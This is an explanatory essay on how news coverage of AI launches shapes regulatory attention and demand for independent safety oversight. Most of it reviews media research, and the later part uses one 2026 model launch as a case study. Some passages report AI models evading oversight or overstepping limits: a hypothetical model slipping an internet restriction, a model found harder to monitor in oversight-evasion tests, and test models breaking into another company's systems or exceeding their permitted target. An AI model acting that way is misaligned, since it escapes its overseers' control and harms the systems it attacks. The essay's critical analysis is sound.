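# How news coverage of AI developers and product launches shapes regulatory attention to safety risks

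## What is the claim about news coverage and AI oversight?

A small number of companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. News about a new model often begins with the company's own announcement, and the company does much of the safety testing itself. Independent oversight means checks by bodies the developer does not control, such as a regulator, a government testing institute, or an outside auditor with real access. Whether a country sets up such checks depends partly on how much voters, legislators and officials want them.

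Many critics think the press weakens that demand through celebratory coverage, which mainly presents launches and companies as achievements, or founders as visionaries, and gives little space to risks or outside evidence. They argue that this coverage leads readers and politicians to think little about what could go wrong, so few of them ask for outside scrutiny.

The clearest statement of the argument concerns a different industry. *Words Matter* (Harnett, 2020) argues that years of uncritical reporting on Uber, TaskRabbit and similar "gig" companies helped convince the public and regulators that these were innovative technology platforms, unlike existing corporations. In this account, politicians adopted the language, academics amplified it, and legislatures eventually wrote it into laws that legalised the companies' business models. This history is plausible, but the companies also lobbied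 and had many customers who liked cheap rides, and either factor might have produced the same laws even if the press had been hostile.

Researchers disagree about how favourable news coverage of AI is. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen reviewed the research as director of the Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism at Oxford. He concluded that coverage is mostly led by industry and generally positive, though many technologists complain that the press is obsessed with killer robots. *AI Hype in Journalism* (Dodds and colleagues, 2026) attributes hype to journalism's norms and the standing of technical experts, among other things, which suggests that a few more careful reporters would not eliminate it. However, *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek and colleagues, 2026) found that the tone in three leading US dailies was mostly cautious,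 but more positive where only developers or vendors spoke about their own tools.

### The claim and its rivals

A test of the claim would compare two news articles about the same launch, equal in length and prominence, one admiring and one that gives space to risks and outside evidence. If the critics are right, people and officials who read the admiring version will pay less attention to safety risks and therefore want independent oversight less. The claim could fail at either step. Readers may worry just as much after an admiring article, or they may worry less and still want oversight, just as people who aren't afraid of flying still want aircraft inspected.

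One rival account holds that the amount of coverage matters and its tone hardly does. When a launch fills the front pages, people start to wonder what might go wrong with AI, and demand for oversight rises even if the articles are flattering. The sociologist Allan Mazur proposed something close to this in the early 1980s, when he suggested that public reaction against a technology seems to rise with the quantity of coverage. Gutteling (2005), in *Mazur's hypothesis on technology controversy and media*, reports that Mazur had judged public reaction only by indirect signs, such as the size of demonstrations or the number of threatening letters. Gutteling compared media content with public reactions directly, for modern biotechnology, and the data did not support the hypothesis. One negative result on one technology does not settle the matter for AI, but it does mean that Mazur's idea is not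 an established regularity.

The other rival account is that coverage mostly follows events and the arguments powerful people are already having, so a change in tone would change little. Swedish evidence gives this some support. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) analysed 74 opinion pieces about AI in Swedish newspapers, from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Academics wrote 31 of them and politicians 14. The paper also cites earlier work by Holmberg on computers and robotics, which found that Swedish voters took their views from party representatives and not the other way round. This evidence only partly supports the account, because the elite that led the AI debate was academic and politicians were fairly quiet. It also doesn't establish whether reporters follow officials, since opinion pieces only show who gets to argue in print.

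The critics' claim and the rival claim about quantity can both be true because they rest on different comparisons. A large number of flattering articles might leave the public more worried about AI than no coverage would, but less worried than a similar number of sceptical articles would. A study that compares launch weeks with quiet weeks therefore measures the effect of quantity. Testing the critics' claim requires comparing admiring with sceptical coverage of similar launches.

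### Agenda-setting and framing

Agenda-setting is the effect of news on which issues people and officials treat as important. The classic study is McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they asked 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote, to name the key issues regardless of what the candidates were saying. They also sorted the political content of the nine news outlets that served the town by topic. The weight the outlets gave the main issues in their prominent stories had a correlation of 0.967 with the weight voters gave them, where 1 is a perfect match.

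That number is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers only a handful of issues and compares all the voters as a group with all the media as a group. It does not show that any individual voter learned anything from any particular newspaper. McCombs and Shaw say that the correlations do not prove the effect. The correlations are consistent with a remark they quote from the political scientist Bernard Cohen, that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

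Agenda-setting alone favours the rival claim that more news about launches makes AI seem more important. The critics' argument also needs framing, which Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them stand out, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy.

Suppose a company releases a model with a long technical document that reports a record score on a programming test. Many pages later, the document mentions that in one trial the model got around a restriction meant to keep it off the internet. Two reporters work from this document.

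| | Article A: a coding record | Article B: an evaded restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Programmers waste hours on dull work | A product now on sale slipped its limits in testing |
| Cause | Earlier models were too weak | The company marked its own tests and chose its own release date |
| Judgement | The founder's bet has paid off | Releasing it before outsiders had looked was careless |
| Remedy | Adopt it quickly | Give outside testers access before release |

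Both articles can be accurate in every sentence. Readers of article A come away with no false belief, but it doesn't occur to them that somebody else might have tested the model. Entman holds that such omissions can matter as much as what a text includes. His example is the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, when news coverage presented two remedies, war soon or sanctions with war probably later, and left out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Without publicity, negotiation won few supporters, so political leaders felt no pressure to consider it. If launch stories omit independent testing of AI in the same way, demand for it could stay low without anyone arguing against it.

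Quoting a worried academic in the twelfth paragraph of article A would not change much. Entman distinguishes between scattering opposing facts through a story and challenging its frame, and he thinks reporters who follow the rules of objectivity still often let the most skilful media manipulators impose their own frames. He also warns that a frame a researcher finds in a text may not influence readers who already hold firm views. Experiments are needed to establish how much framing affects readers of AI news.

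Agenda-setting and framing overlap. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, explain that since 1972 agenda-setting research has widened from the prominence of issues to also cover the prominence of particular attributes of an issue, which brings it close to framing. For an AI product launch, agenda-setting concerns how many people are thinking about AI, while framing concerns whether they think of it as a product, a national contest or a hazard.

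### Three routes from news to oversight

The most familiar route from news coverage to regulation is through public opinion. Coverage worries or reassures readers, pollsters and representatives notice, and politicians respond. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, point out that citizens can influence regulation as voters and decide as consumers whether to use the technology.

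News can also influence officials directly. Ministers, legislators and agency staff read the papers, and they may act before public opinion shifts. *Media and agenda setting* (Cook, Tyler and colleagues, 1983) studied a single media event and found that it changed how important both the public and policymakers thought the issue was. However, the change in public opinion did not appear to have led to the change in policy. In *A Failure to Communicate*, Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner (2013) observe that the public's agenda and the policymakers' agenda have been studied in two separate research programmes, and that researchers in the two ought to communicate more. So an opinion poll that shows no change after a launch is weak evidence that the coverage had no effect on government.

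The remaining route is through a developer's reputation with its customers. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models this as a game. Building a safe product costs the developer extra. Users gain from adopting a safe product and lose from adopting an unsafe one, and they can rely on media reports to tell them apart. A developer that reporters flag as unsafe loses users, which can make safety worth the extra cost.

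Three real cases illustrate the claim that news coverage can put pressure on companies to change their behaviour. In May 2024 Google added short AI-written answers to its search results, and one suggested putting glue in pizza sauce. Google adjusted the feature after the story spread on social media and then in traditional outlets. Apple apologised and made its review of Siri recordings opt-in after the Guardian reported that contractors had been listening to private recordings. OpenAI dropped contract clauses that stopped departing employees from disparaging the company after Vox exposed them.

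Celebratory coverage would weaken this pressure by giving customers no reason to hesitate. Reputational pressure also depends on reporters going back to a product once people are using it. Outlets rarely do this, the journalism professor Marisa Porto said in Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* (2026). Even when reputational pressure works, the company corrects itself and outsiders gain no access to anything. A quick correction may also make people feel that they don't need a regulator.

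### Attention to AI, attention to its risks, and support for oversight

Arguments about the press often confuse these. In a hypothetical country, articles about AI triple in the month after a big launch. The share of people who name AI among the most important issues rises from 3 to 9 percent, and the share who worry about accidents or misuse rises from 40 to 44 percent. The share who want outside testing before release stays at 60 percent, because some people have become more nervous while others have decided that the country must not fall behind. Parliament holds two hearings, both on how to build data centres faster. Someone who counted articles or hearings would report a surge of interest in governing AI, even though support for independent oversight had not changed.

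Experiments on other subjects have found a similar gap between the news's effects on factual beliefs and on policy views. In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) worked with Focus Online, a very large German news site, to randomly assign participants to read true or false news. They ran four experiments, on crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity, each with more than 3,200 participants. The site's editorial choices had large effects on factual beliefs but close to zero effect on political attitudes and policy preferences, at least in the short term. The experiments varied whether the news was true, not how admiring it was, so the result does not refute the critics. It does mean that if a study finds readers better or worse informed about AI risk, we can't infer anything from that about their support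 for regulation.

Attention to AI risk can also mean attention to different risks. In the news articles that Allaham and colleagues collected, right-leaning US outlets gave most prominence to malicious use of AI, and left-leaning ones to its social, economic and environmental harms. A reader who worries about jobs lost to AI may have no opinion on whether a government laboratory should test the next frontier model.

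Survey research on AI also uses terms loosely. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found researchers using perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance and trust almost interchangeably, although the words mean different things. Acceptance, for instance, is willingness to use AI, and a person can use a chatbot daily while distrusting the company behind it and wanting it inspected.

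### Measures, and why timing does not show cause

| What researchers want to know | Usual measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to AI | Counts of articles, posts or searches; surveys that ask for the most important issues | Any AI news raises them, including news about share prices |
| Attention to safety risks | Share of articles with risk at their centre; survey questions about worry | They lump together very different risks |
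| Support for independent oversight | Survey questions about a named check, such as outside testing before release | Wording shifts the answers, and agreeing costs nothing |
| Regulatory attention | Hearings, bills, inquiries, investigations, staff, budgets | The activity may aim to promote AI |

These counts depend heavily on the coding rules. Bruinsma and colleagues began with 318 Swedish opinion pieces that mentioned AI, kept only the 74 that were really about it, and recorded a risk only where it was part of the core argument. A keyword search would have given a much larger and less informative number. Nearly 60 percent of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed relied on surveys, but only 12.4 percent used survey experiments, which vary what respondents read and so can show what changed their minds.

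Regulatory attention, meaning observable official activity on an issue, is easier to count than opinion but no easier to interpret. Some activities take officials much more effort than others. A hearing takes a day, and a legislator can introduce a bill mainly for the press release, but an investigation occupies lawyers for months, often out of public view. New staff and funding are the most convincing sign of commitment, but they tend to arrive a year or more after whatever prompted them. Someone also has to read the content before counting any of this activity as demand for independent oversight, because a bill might subsidise a developer rather than give an outside body access to its models.

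*Science Use in Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2015) measures news coverage by counting Washington Post articles about a US agency in the 90 days before that agency released its analysis of a new rule. This is practical, but the articles concern the agency in general, and most may have nothing to do with the rule.

If hearings on AI safety become rarer after a run of admiring coverage, the coverage may be the reason. But legislators may have tried the product and been impressed, or the company may have lobbied hardest in the same weeks. Officials' support for the industry may also have led to the coverage, if ministers gave friendly speeches and reporters wrote them up. When coverage and official activity rise together, the launch may have caused both.

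McCombs and Shaw faced the same objection, that voters and the media were merely responding to the same events. They answered that few voters ever see a presidential candidate in person, so nearly everything people know about a campaign comes from the media, directly or second hand. That answer was good for 1968 but is poor for AI, because hundreds of millions of people use the products themselves and officials hear from the companies directly.

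Better studies use variation in news coverage that is unrelated to the underlying events. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, got mostly small US outlets to publish stories on agreed policy subjects in weeks chosen at random. Over the week, social media posts in those policy areas rose by a total of about 63 percent of a normal day's volume. This establishes that coverage affects what people talk about, but not that it affects what they want government to do.

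*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, by Eisensee and Strömberg, uses the timing of unrelated news as a substitute for a randomised experiment. Across about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002, the United States was less likely to provide relief when a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games, that had no bearing on the victims' need. This is crowding out, in which one story takes the attention that another would have received. AI launches are harder to study in this way because the company chooses the date and may choose it with the news calendar in mind.

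## What does news coverage of AI developers and launches say?

Researchers who study press coverage of AI usually use content analysis, which means classifying a sample of articles by fixed rules. Depending on the study, they record an article's subject, the people it quotes, the risks it mentions or its overall tone. These measures are not interchangeable. A newspaper could base most of its AI stories on company announcements and still be skeptical of every one, so evidence that companies choose the subject does not show that the coverage is celebratory.

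### Before ChatGPT

Much of the case that the press covers AI uncritically goes back to British research from 2018. *An Industry-Led Debate*, by Brennen and Nielsen, analysed eight months of reporting in six mainstream UK outlets. Nearly 60 percent of the articles dealt with new industry products, announcements or initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Industry supplied 33 percent of the sources, almost twice as many as academia and six times as many as government.

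Brennen and Nielsen concluded that the outlets often amplified companies' self-interested claims about AI and presented it mainly as a private commercial matter, which undercut the role of public action. If they are right, British articles were leaving out a remedy in the way Entman describes. But the 60 percent figure supports the critics less than it first appears to, because it measures what prompted the articles, not how many of them were admiring.

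American newspapers of the same period covered benefits and risks more evenly. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) examined a random sample of 399 articles published between January 2009 and September 2018 in five US newspapers, with the New York Times supplying the most. At least one benefit of AI appeared in 52.9 percent of the articles and at least one risk in 47.6 percent. The articles described the common risks, such as misuse and job losses, more specifically than any of the benefits, but they were vaguer about threats to human existence.

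The balance between benefits and risks differed greatly by type of story. Of the 143 articles mainly about business, 51 mentioned only benefits and 15 only risks, and about two thirds mentioned no risk. Of the 49 articles mainly about politics and policy, 6 mentioned only benefits and 16 only risks. A product launch is usually a business story, so the critics' description fits launches better than it fits AI news as a whole. The share of articles that touched on ethics also rose at the end of the period, from 8.1 percent in 2017 to 26.8 percent in 2018.

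Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, worked on a much larger scale. They were researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, and they searched 7.9 million articles that 325 US news sources published between 2012 and 2020. Of these, 125,567 mentioned AI. They then looked for set phrases that marked four frames:

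- the race frame, which presents AI development as a contest between countries or companies
- "killer robots", about weapons that choose their own targets
- "world without work", about machines replacing human labour
- "economic gold rush", about AI creating enormous wealth

| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Peak year, as a share of AI articles | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Uses in three press-release services | Uses in the New York Times |
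|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 1,702 | 2015 | 1.3% | 509 | 105 |
| World without work | 688 | 2015 | 0.5% | 78 | 79 |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 2018 | 0.6% | 301 | 7 |
| Killer robots | 480 | 2015 | 0.2% | 36 | 121 |

Between 2015 and 2020, the two frightening frames became less common and the gold-rush frame became more common, which Imbrie and colleagues connect with the growing commercial use of AI. The last two columns suggest that some of this apparent optimism in the press may come from companies issuing more press releases. The database included PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, which distribute such releases and account for about 45 percent of all gold-rush uses. The New York Times used that frame seven times in nine years.

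Together, the four frames appeared in only 2.6 percent of the articles that mentioned AI. Many of the other articles were plain financial reporting, but the method also misses a lot. It would not count a long, flattering profile of a founder that never used a phrase like "AI revolution".

*Disappointment or hype?*, the study that found a mostly cautious tone in three leading US dailies, also counted their AI articles by year. The count peaked in 2019, declined, and then surged sharply in 2023 after ChatGPT came out. The 208 articles that the study's coders read closely date from July 2021 to June 2022, a quiet period for AI coverage, and almost half come from the Wall Street Journal. The caution they found is good evidence of how elite newspapers covered AI when it was not big news, but not of how the same newspapers covered it during the ChatGPT boom.

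### Which risks get reported

The most detailed evidence on risk coverage during the boom years comes from a study by Allaham and colleagues of online news in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to code the articles and checked samples of its work by hand. Of the 31,252 articles they could download, 12,385 (about 40 percent) reported at least one harm from AI. The table shows the share of those 12,385 articles that mentioned each of four kinds of risk.

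| Country | Social, economic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

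A fifth category covers AI systems that fail, have serious limitations or have dangerous capabilities, and it is the closest to the safety of frontier models. It came up most often in Israel, at 21.4 percent, and the United States, at 20.0 percent. Only about 40 percent of the downloaded articles reported any harm, so a reader would have seen this kind of risk in very roughly one AI article in twelve.

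Even that may overstate the attention to frontier models, because the category mixes very different concerns. Left-leaning US outlets tended to write about weak products, such as a chatbot whose crude guardrails users could easily break, while right-leaning outlets wrote more about the loss of control over civilisation. The "malicious use" category is just as mixed. In right-leaning outlets, it included fears that the government would use AI to push a leftist agenda. Very few articles, all in left-leaning outlets, dealt with AI advising terrorists on biological weapons.

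Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, found a similar order of priorities in a wider sample of 27 countries. Harms to society came first, legal and rights-related harms second, and existential risks second to last, ahead of only environmental risks.

Both samples have the same weakness. In the six-country study, the researchers could download only 17.5 percent of the articles they identified, largely because of paywalls and dead links, so newspapers that charge for access are probably under-represented. The coding also gives one sentence of concern near the end of a product story the same weight as a long investigation. This kind of count can show which risks reporters mention, but not how prominent they are.

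### The fall in positive coverage

The largest recent change in tone appears in figures from CARMA, a commercial media-analysis firm. Its report *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026) classed 57 percent of coverage in 2025 as positive, based on 12,000 articles from 500 leading outlets in 37 markets. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), also from CARMA, classed 47 percent as positive in the first half of 2026, based on 6,006 articles from 500 outlets in 45 markets. Negative coverage rose from 13 to 28 percent, while coverage the firm labels factual or balanced fell from 30 to 25 percent.

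Samples this large should vary by only a point or two by chance, but they cover different sets of countries, and one spans a full year while the other spans six months. Those six months were also unusual, with a war between the United States and Iran and a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military uses of AI. CARMA also sells its analysis to communications departments, and an academic journal would ask for more detail on how it coded the coverage. The direction of the change is credible, but I would not base an argument on its exact size.

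Coverage became gloomier, but it did not include more about the risks that frontier models pose. In 2025, the leading risk in the firm's sample was AI operating beyond meaningful human oversight. Sanchis found that cybercrime, misinformation, autonomous weapons and surveillance overtook it in the first half of 2026. Mentions of AI's opportunities still outnumbered mentions of its risks by two to one, down from about five to two.

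Audits and testing, which bear directly on independent oversight, rose from 6 percent of the governance topics in the 2025 coverage to 17 percent in the first half of 2026. However, AI companies were the most visible participants in stories about testing, so some of this increase may come from publicity for tests that developers ran on their own models.

The same reports measure each company's share of the news coverage of AI companies. OpenAI had 22 percent in 2025 and 21 percent in the first half of 2026. Anthropic rose from 4 to 17 percent, passing Google, which had 16 percent. Sanchis attributes Anthropic's rise to its clashes with the US government over military AI and export controls. A political fight can therefore increase a company's share of coverage, so that share is not a reliable measure of how much publicity its launches get.

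Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, collected 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They used two AI models to judge each article's tone and the lesson it conveyed. About 33 percent of the North American articles were negative, compared with 13 to 15 percent in the other regions. The lessons in North American articles also tended to be about caution, while articles elsewhere gave more weight to innovation and collaboration.

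Piper and Pearman then compared these with 4,000 articles from the same outlets that were not mainly about AI. In North America, about 41 percent of the comparison articles were negative. Coverage in the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times, the Washington Post and Canada's Globe and Mail was therefore more negative on other subjects than on AI. When the researchers took tone into account, the gap in cautionary lessons between North America and the other regions shrank from 15.1 to 5.0 percentage points.

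Whether coverage is "celebratory," as critics say, depends on what it is compared with. The American press looks tougher on AI than Indian or Chinese newspapers, but a little softer on AI than on other subjects. The second comparison is less reliable because the prompts printed in the paper ask how a story represents AI, which doesn't suit articles on other subjects. If the researchers used those prompts for the comparison articles too, the answers may not capture how negative the articles were. The data also end in 2024, so they can't confirm the fall that CARMA reports for 2026.

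### Tone before and after a launch

*Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* (Paluch, 2026), a master's thesis in psychology at the University of Vienna, tested whether AI news becomes more positive when a major model comes out, as it might if launches produce admiring coverage. Paluch scored 14,752 articles from 14 US outlets with software that counts positive and negative words. He then compared the trend in tone over the 30 days before a release with the trend over the 30 days after it, for three OpenAI models: GPT-1 in 2018, GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022.

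Only GPT-3's release was followed by a reliable overall change in tone, a decline. That decline may have had little to do with the model, which came out on 28 May 2020, when the pandemic and the protests over the killing of George Floyd filled the American news. Coverage showed no overall change in tone after ChatGPT's release, but the trend turned upwards in left-leaning and centrist outlets and downwards in right-leaning ones.

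Over the full seven years, tone became more negative, but language about the future became more hopeful, mainly in centrist outlets. Both trends are very small, at about 0.03 standard deviations a year. Paluch suggests that reporters were growing more careful about what AI does now while still presenting its future as an opportunity.

This is a student thesis, but the student registered his hypotheses and methods in advance, which many published studies do not do. The limits of the design are more serious. He searched for the exact phrase "artificial intelligence", so he missed articles that only said "ChatGPT", which are the ones most likely to be about the launch. He also tested for a change in the trend, so he could have missed a sudden jump in tone that then held steady. The sample covers all sorts of AI news, so fifty glowing launch stories could easily go undetected among hundreds of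 articles about school essays, share prices and elections.

CARMA reports the opposite for 2025, with positive coverage spiking around model launches, major conferences and large investment announcements, then fading in between. Both findings can be true if launch stories are favourable and other coverage changes little. They also come from different years and different measures of tone. Sanchis reports that by the first half of 2026, favourable coverage depended less on launches and technical breakthroughs and more on evidence that AI was useful to businesses.

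The research lacks a study that separates launch stories from other AI news and compares how much space each gives to risks and outside evidence. Such a study would measure celebratory coverage directly. Tone is a poor substitute, because a reporter can write a gloomy article and still accept a developer's own account of how powerful its product is. Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, found that British news presented generative AI as revolutionary, important and human-like. A reporter can use all three descriptions in an article that warns readers about the technology, and the article might still help the company market its product.

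### Is "mostly celebratory" still a fair description?

For AI news in general, no. Positive articles are still the largest group in CARMA's worldwide sample, but they are no longer the majority.

The usual complaint that news coverage hypes AI is least fair to leading Western newspapers. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes research on the New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and the Brazilian paper Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT. Reporters were plainly fascinated by such systems, but their coverage was more critical than the complaint assumes. Lee and Park (2026) found in *Framing Generative AI* that when the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal write about generative AI, they mostly discuss its effects on society and the economy, a wider subject than what a new product can do.

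British broadcast coverage looks even harsher. Prolific North's *80,000 mentions and most are negative*, a trade-press article about an industry white paper, reports that broadcasters mostly associate AI in finance with scams and fraud. ChatGPT accounts for 70 percent of the mentions in education, almost always as a plagiarism threat. However, these stories are about what fraudsters and pupils do with AI, and they barely mention the developers.

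In some countries, little news coverage of AI is negative even now. Biały and colleagues cite an analysis of Chinese state-aligned media that found constant appeals to national pride and optimism and almost no mention of risk. The Indian and Middle Eastern newspapers in Piper and Pearman's sample were less one-sided, but fewer than one in six of their AI articles were negative. By contrast, Sanchis found that European outlets presented AI's risks as more severe than outlets in other regions did.

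The kind of story probably affects the tone of coverage as much as the country does. The favourable coverage appears in business articles, press releases and pieces that quote only developers or vendors about their own tools. Coverage of investment in AI was 69 percent positive in 2025, well above the average for AI news, according to CARMA. But stories about adopting and investing in AI became more negative in the first half of 2026, as reporters began to ask whether the spending was producing anything and to link new AI systems to layoffs.

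The critics' case is strongest when limited to launch stories that reporters write from the company's announcement without calling anyone outside the company. Nobody in this literature has counted how many such stories appeared in 2026, or how many people read them compared with the gloomier coverage around them.

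## Why does launch coverage lean on companies and their founders?

On launch day, the company controls nearly everything a reporter needs, including the product, the test results, access to the people who built it and the release time. A reporter who wants other evidence has to find it alone, often in an afternoon.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 shows how launch coverage leans on companies, and that reporters who depend on a company don't always cover it favorably.

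### One launch, step by step

OpenAI itself released alarming news about GPT-6 Astra before the launch. In *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Fried (2026) reports for Axios that the company had slowed the release to do more safety testing. Earlier that week, it announced that Astra was coming soon, but that only a small group of trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "critical" for cybersecurity, which means it may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

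On launch day, OpenAI held a closed briefing for reporters. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended it with "Welcome to the AGI era". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that OpenAI also gave his outlet, VentureBeat, its launch materials in advance. His article went online 12 seconds after 18:00 UTC, and Fried's followed seven seconds later. Both put Brockman's closing line in the headline. Neither mentions an embargo, an agreement to hold a story until a set time, but the timing is hard to explain without one.

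Embargoes give reporters time to understand something complicated before they publish. Scientific journals that use them commonly let reporters show a paper to outside experts for comment. A company can set stricter terms, and if reporters can't show the material to anyone, they can quote only the company's own people when the embargo lifts.

Everyone Fried quoted worked for OpenAI. Franzen's account of what Astra can do relies on Brockman, two OpenAI researchers and the company's own figures. The coverage also shows signs of haste, as Franzen describes OpenAI training Astra on more than 100,000 "DBUs", where Fried writes GPUs, the chips used to train AI.

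Even so, both articles include details a marketing department would have left out. Franzen warned that Astra's reported score of 98.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, was not directly comparable with other models' scores because OpenAI had run the test with its own supporting software. Fried reported that Astra was harder to monitor than OpenAI would like in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and that the company called this decline in monitorability serious. She also noted that OpenAI had disclosed in July that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

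Readers can learn about serious risks from a launch story with only one company in it, if the company has disclosed them. But the story doesn't include anyone who has looked at the same evidence and might interpret it differently.

Other outlets followed that evening. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, summarised OpenAI's claims for Semafor, including that Astra surpassed its rival Anthropic's best models. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* drew on the same press call and quoted Brockman as saying that safety "has to become our top priority". It also repeated OpenAI's claim that Astra could cut apartment hunting from six hours to under ten minutes.

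The most sceptical of these same-day reports came from The Next Web, more than four and a half hours after the release. Brockman had told reporters that the US government reviewed Astra and requested no changes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, pointed out that this review is voluntary and, under its own terms, is not a clearance to release. The European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market. Constantin had no more access to Astra than anyone else that day, but she got a more useful story by asking who was entitled to check it.

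### Where independent safety evidence goes missing

| Stage | What reporters have | Independent evidence on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Company statements and leaks | Outside testers may have some, but often cannot publish it |
| Briefing | Demonstrations, scores, executives | Only what the company chooses to present |
| Release | The announcement and a long safety document | Some, inside the company's document |
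| First hours | Other outlets' stories and quick reactions | Very little, because hardly anyone has had time to test |
| Following weeks | Outside tests and users' experience | More, but fewer reporters are looking |

Outsiders did test Astra before its release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the launch, has sections on evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and by Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI systems. According to the table of contents, these sections take up about four of the first 70 pages. Reporters could quote them immediately, but they were part of OpenAI's own document, published at the same time as everything else.

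The outside testers best placed to comment on a new model may also not be free to speak to reporters on launch day, because of the terms on which they got access. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, evaluated an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave it unusual access, including the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published. METR disclosed these terms at the top of its post. They don't prove that OpenAI softened anything, and a company has fair reasons to check for trade secrets.

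Outsiders can check claims about ability much more easily than claims about safety. For example, OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's puzzle score as 99.9 percent, slightly above Franzen's figure. Live Science's follow-up, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, reports that the score fell to 62.7 percent on the test's standard setup, which is the same for every developer. The organisation behind the test could establish this because it owns the puzzles and needs only ordinary access to the model. But a tester checking whether a model hides its reasoning from monitors may need the raw chain of thought, which the company can withhold.

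The same announcement called Astra the world's "most intelligent and aligned model", where "aligned" roughly means that it does what people intend. As evidence, OpenAI described a new test based on the Hugging Face incident, which checked whether a model given a very hard task would go beyond the target it was allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the public product, did so 48 percent of the time, and Astra never did. The result is worth reporting, but OpenAI knew which failure it wanted to eliminate, designed the test for it and decided to publish the result. On launch day, reporters could not find out how Astra would do on a similar test written by somebody else.

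Companies also have a good deal of influence over what "safety" covers. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) analyses 75 safety-related documents from three generative AI companies. The documents spread responsibility among companies, users and governments without making clear who is accountable, and they describe governance mainly through internal committees and selective calls for regulation. The paper concludes that this language makes the companies look like responsible stewards while limiting outside oversight. Because the paper interprets company texts, it can't show that reporters absorb the language, but it helps explain how a careful article about a system card can stay within the company's idea of what needed testing.

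Newsrooms most often skip follow-up reporting, the step that could bring in independent evidence. Marisa Porto, the journalism professor who made that complaint to Straight Arrow, blames speed and money. New models arrive constantly, a day-late story loses much of its value, and newsrooms under financial pressure can't spare people for slower work. Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic added that reporters crowd onto the same subject because, when it fills their social media feeds, it seems to be what everyone is talking about. Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, is a little more hopeful. He describes a cycle that begins with wild promises, moves on to utopian and dystopian stories, and leads to more nuanced coverage some months later.

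A safety decision may come before those months have passed. Live Science had a new reason to publish its article, because OpenAI had by then abandoned the planned release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Without such an event, an editor has little reason to return to a model readers have already heard about.

### Money and access

Many publishers now earn money from the companies they cover. OpenAI has licensed journalism from the Associated Press, Axel Springer, the Financial Times, The Atlantic, Vox Media, Time and others for use in its products. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's 2024 agreement with the newspaper's parent, News Corp, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. In 2025, OpenAI also agreed to fund new Axios newsrooms in four American cities.

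Editors might go easy on AI companies that pay to license their publication's work. Publishers reply that the people who negotiate these licences have no say over stories, and Vox prints a disclosure saying so on its articles about OpenAI.

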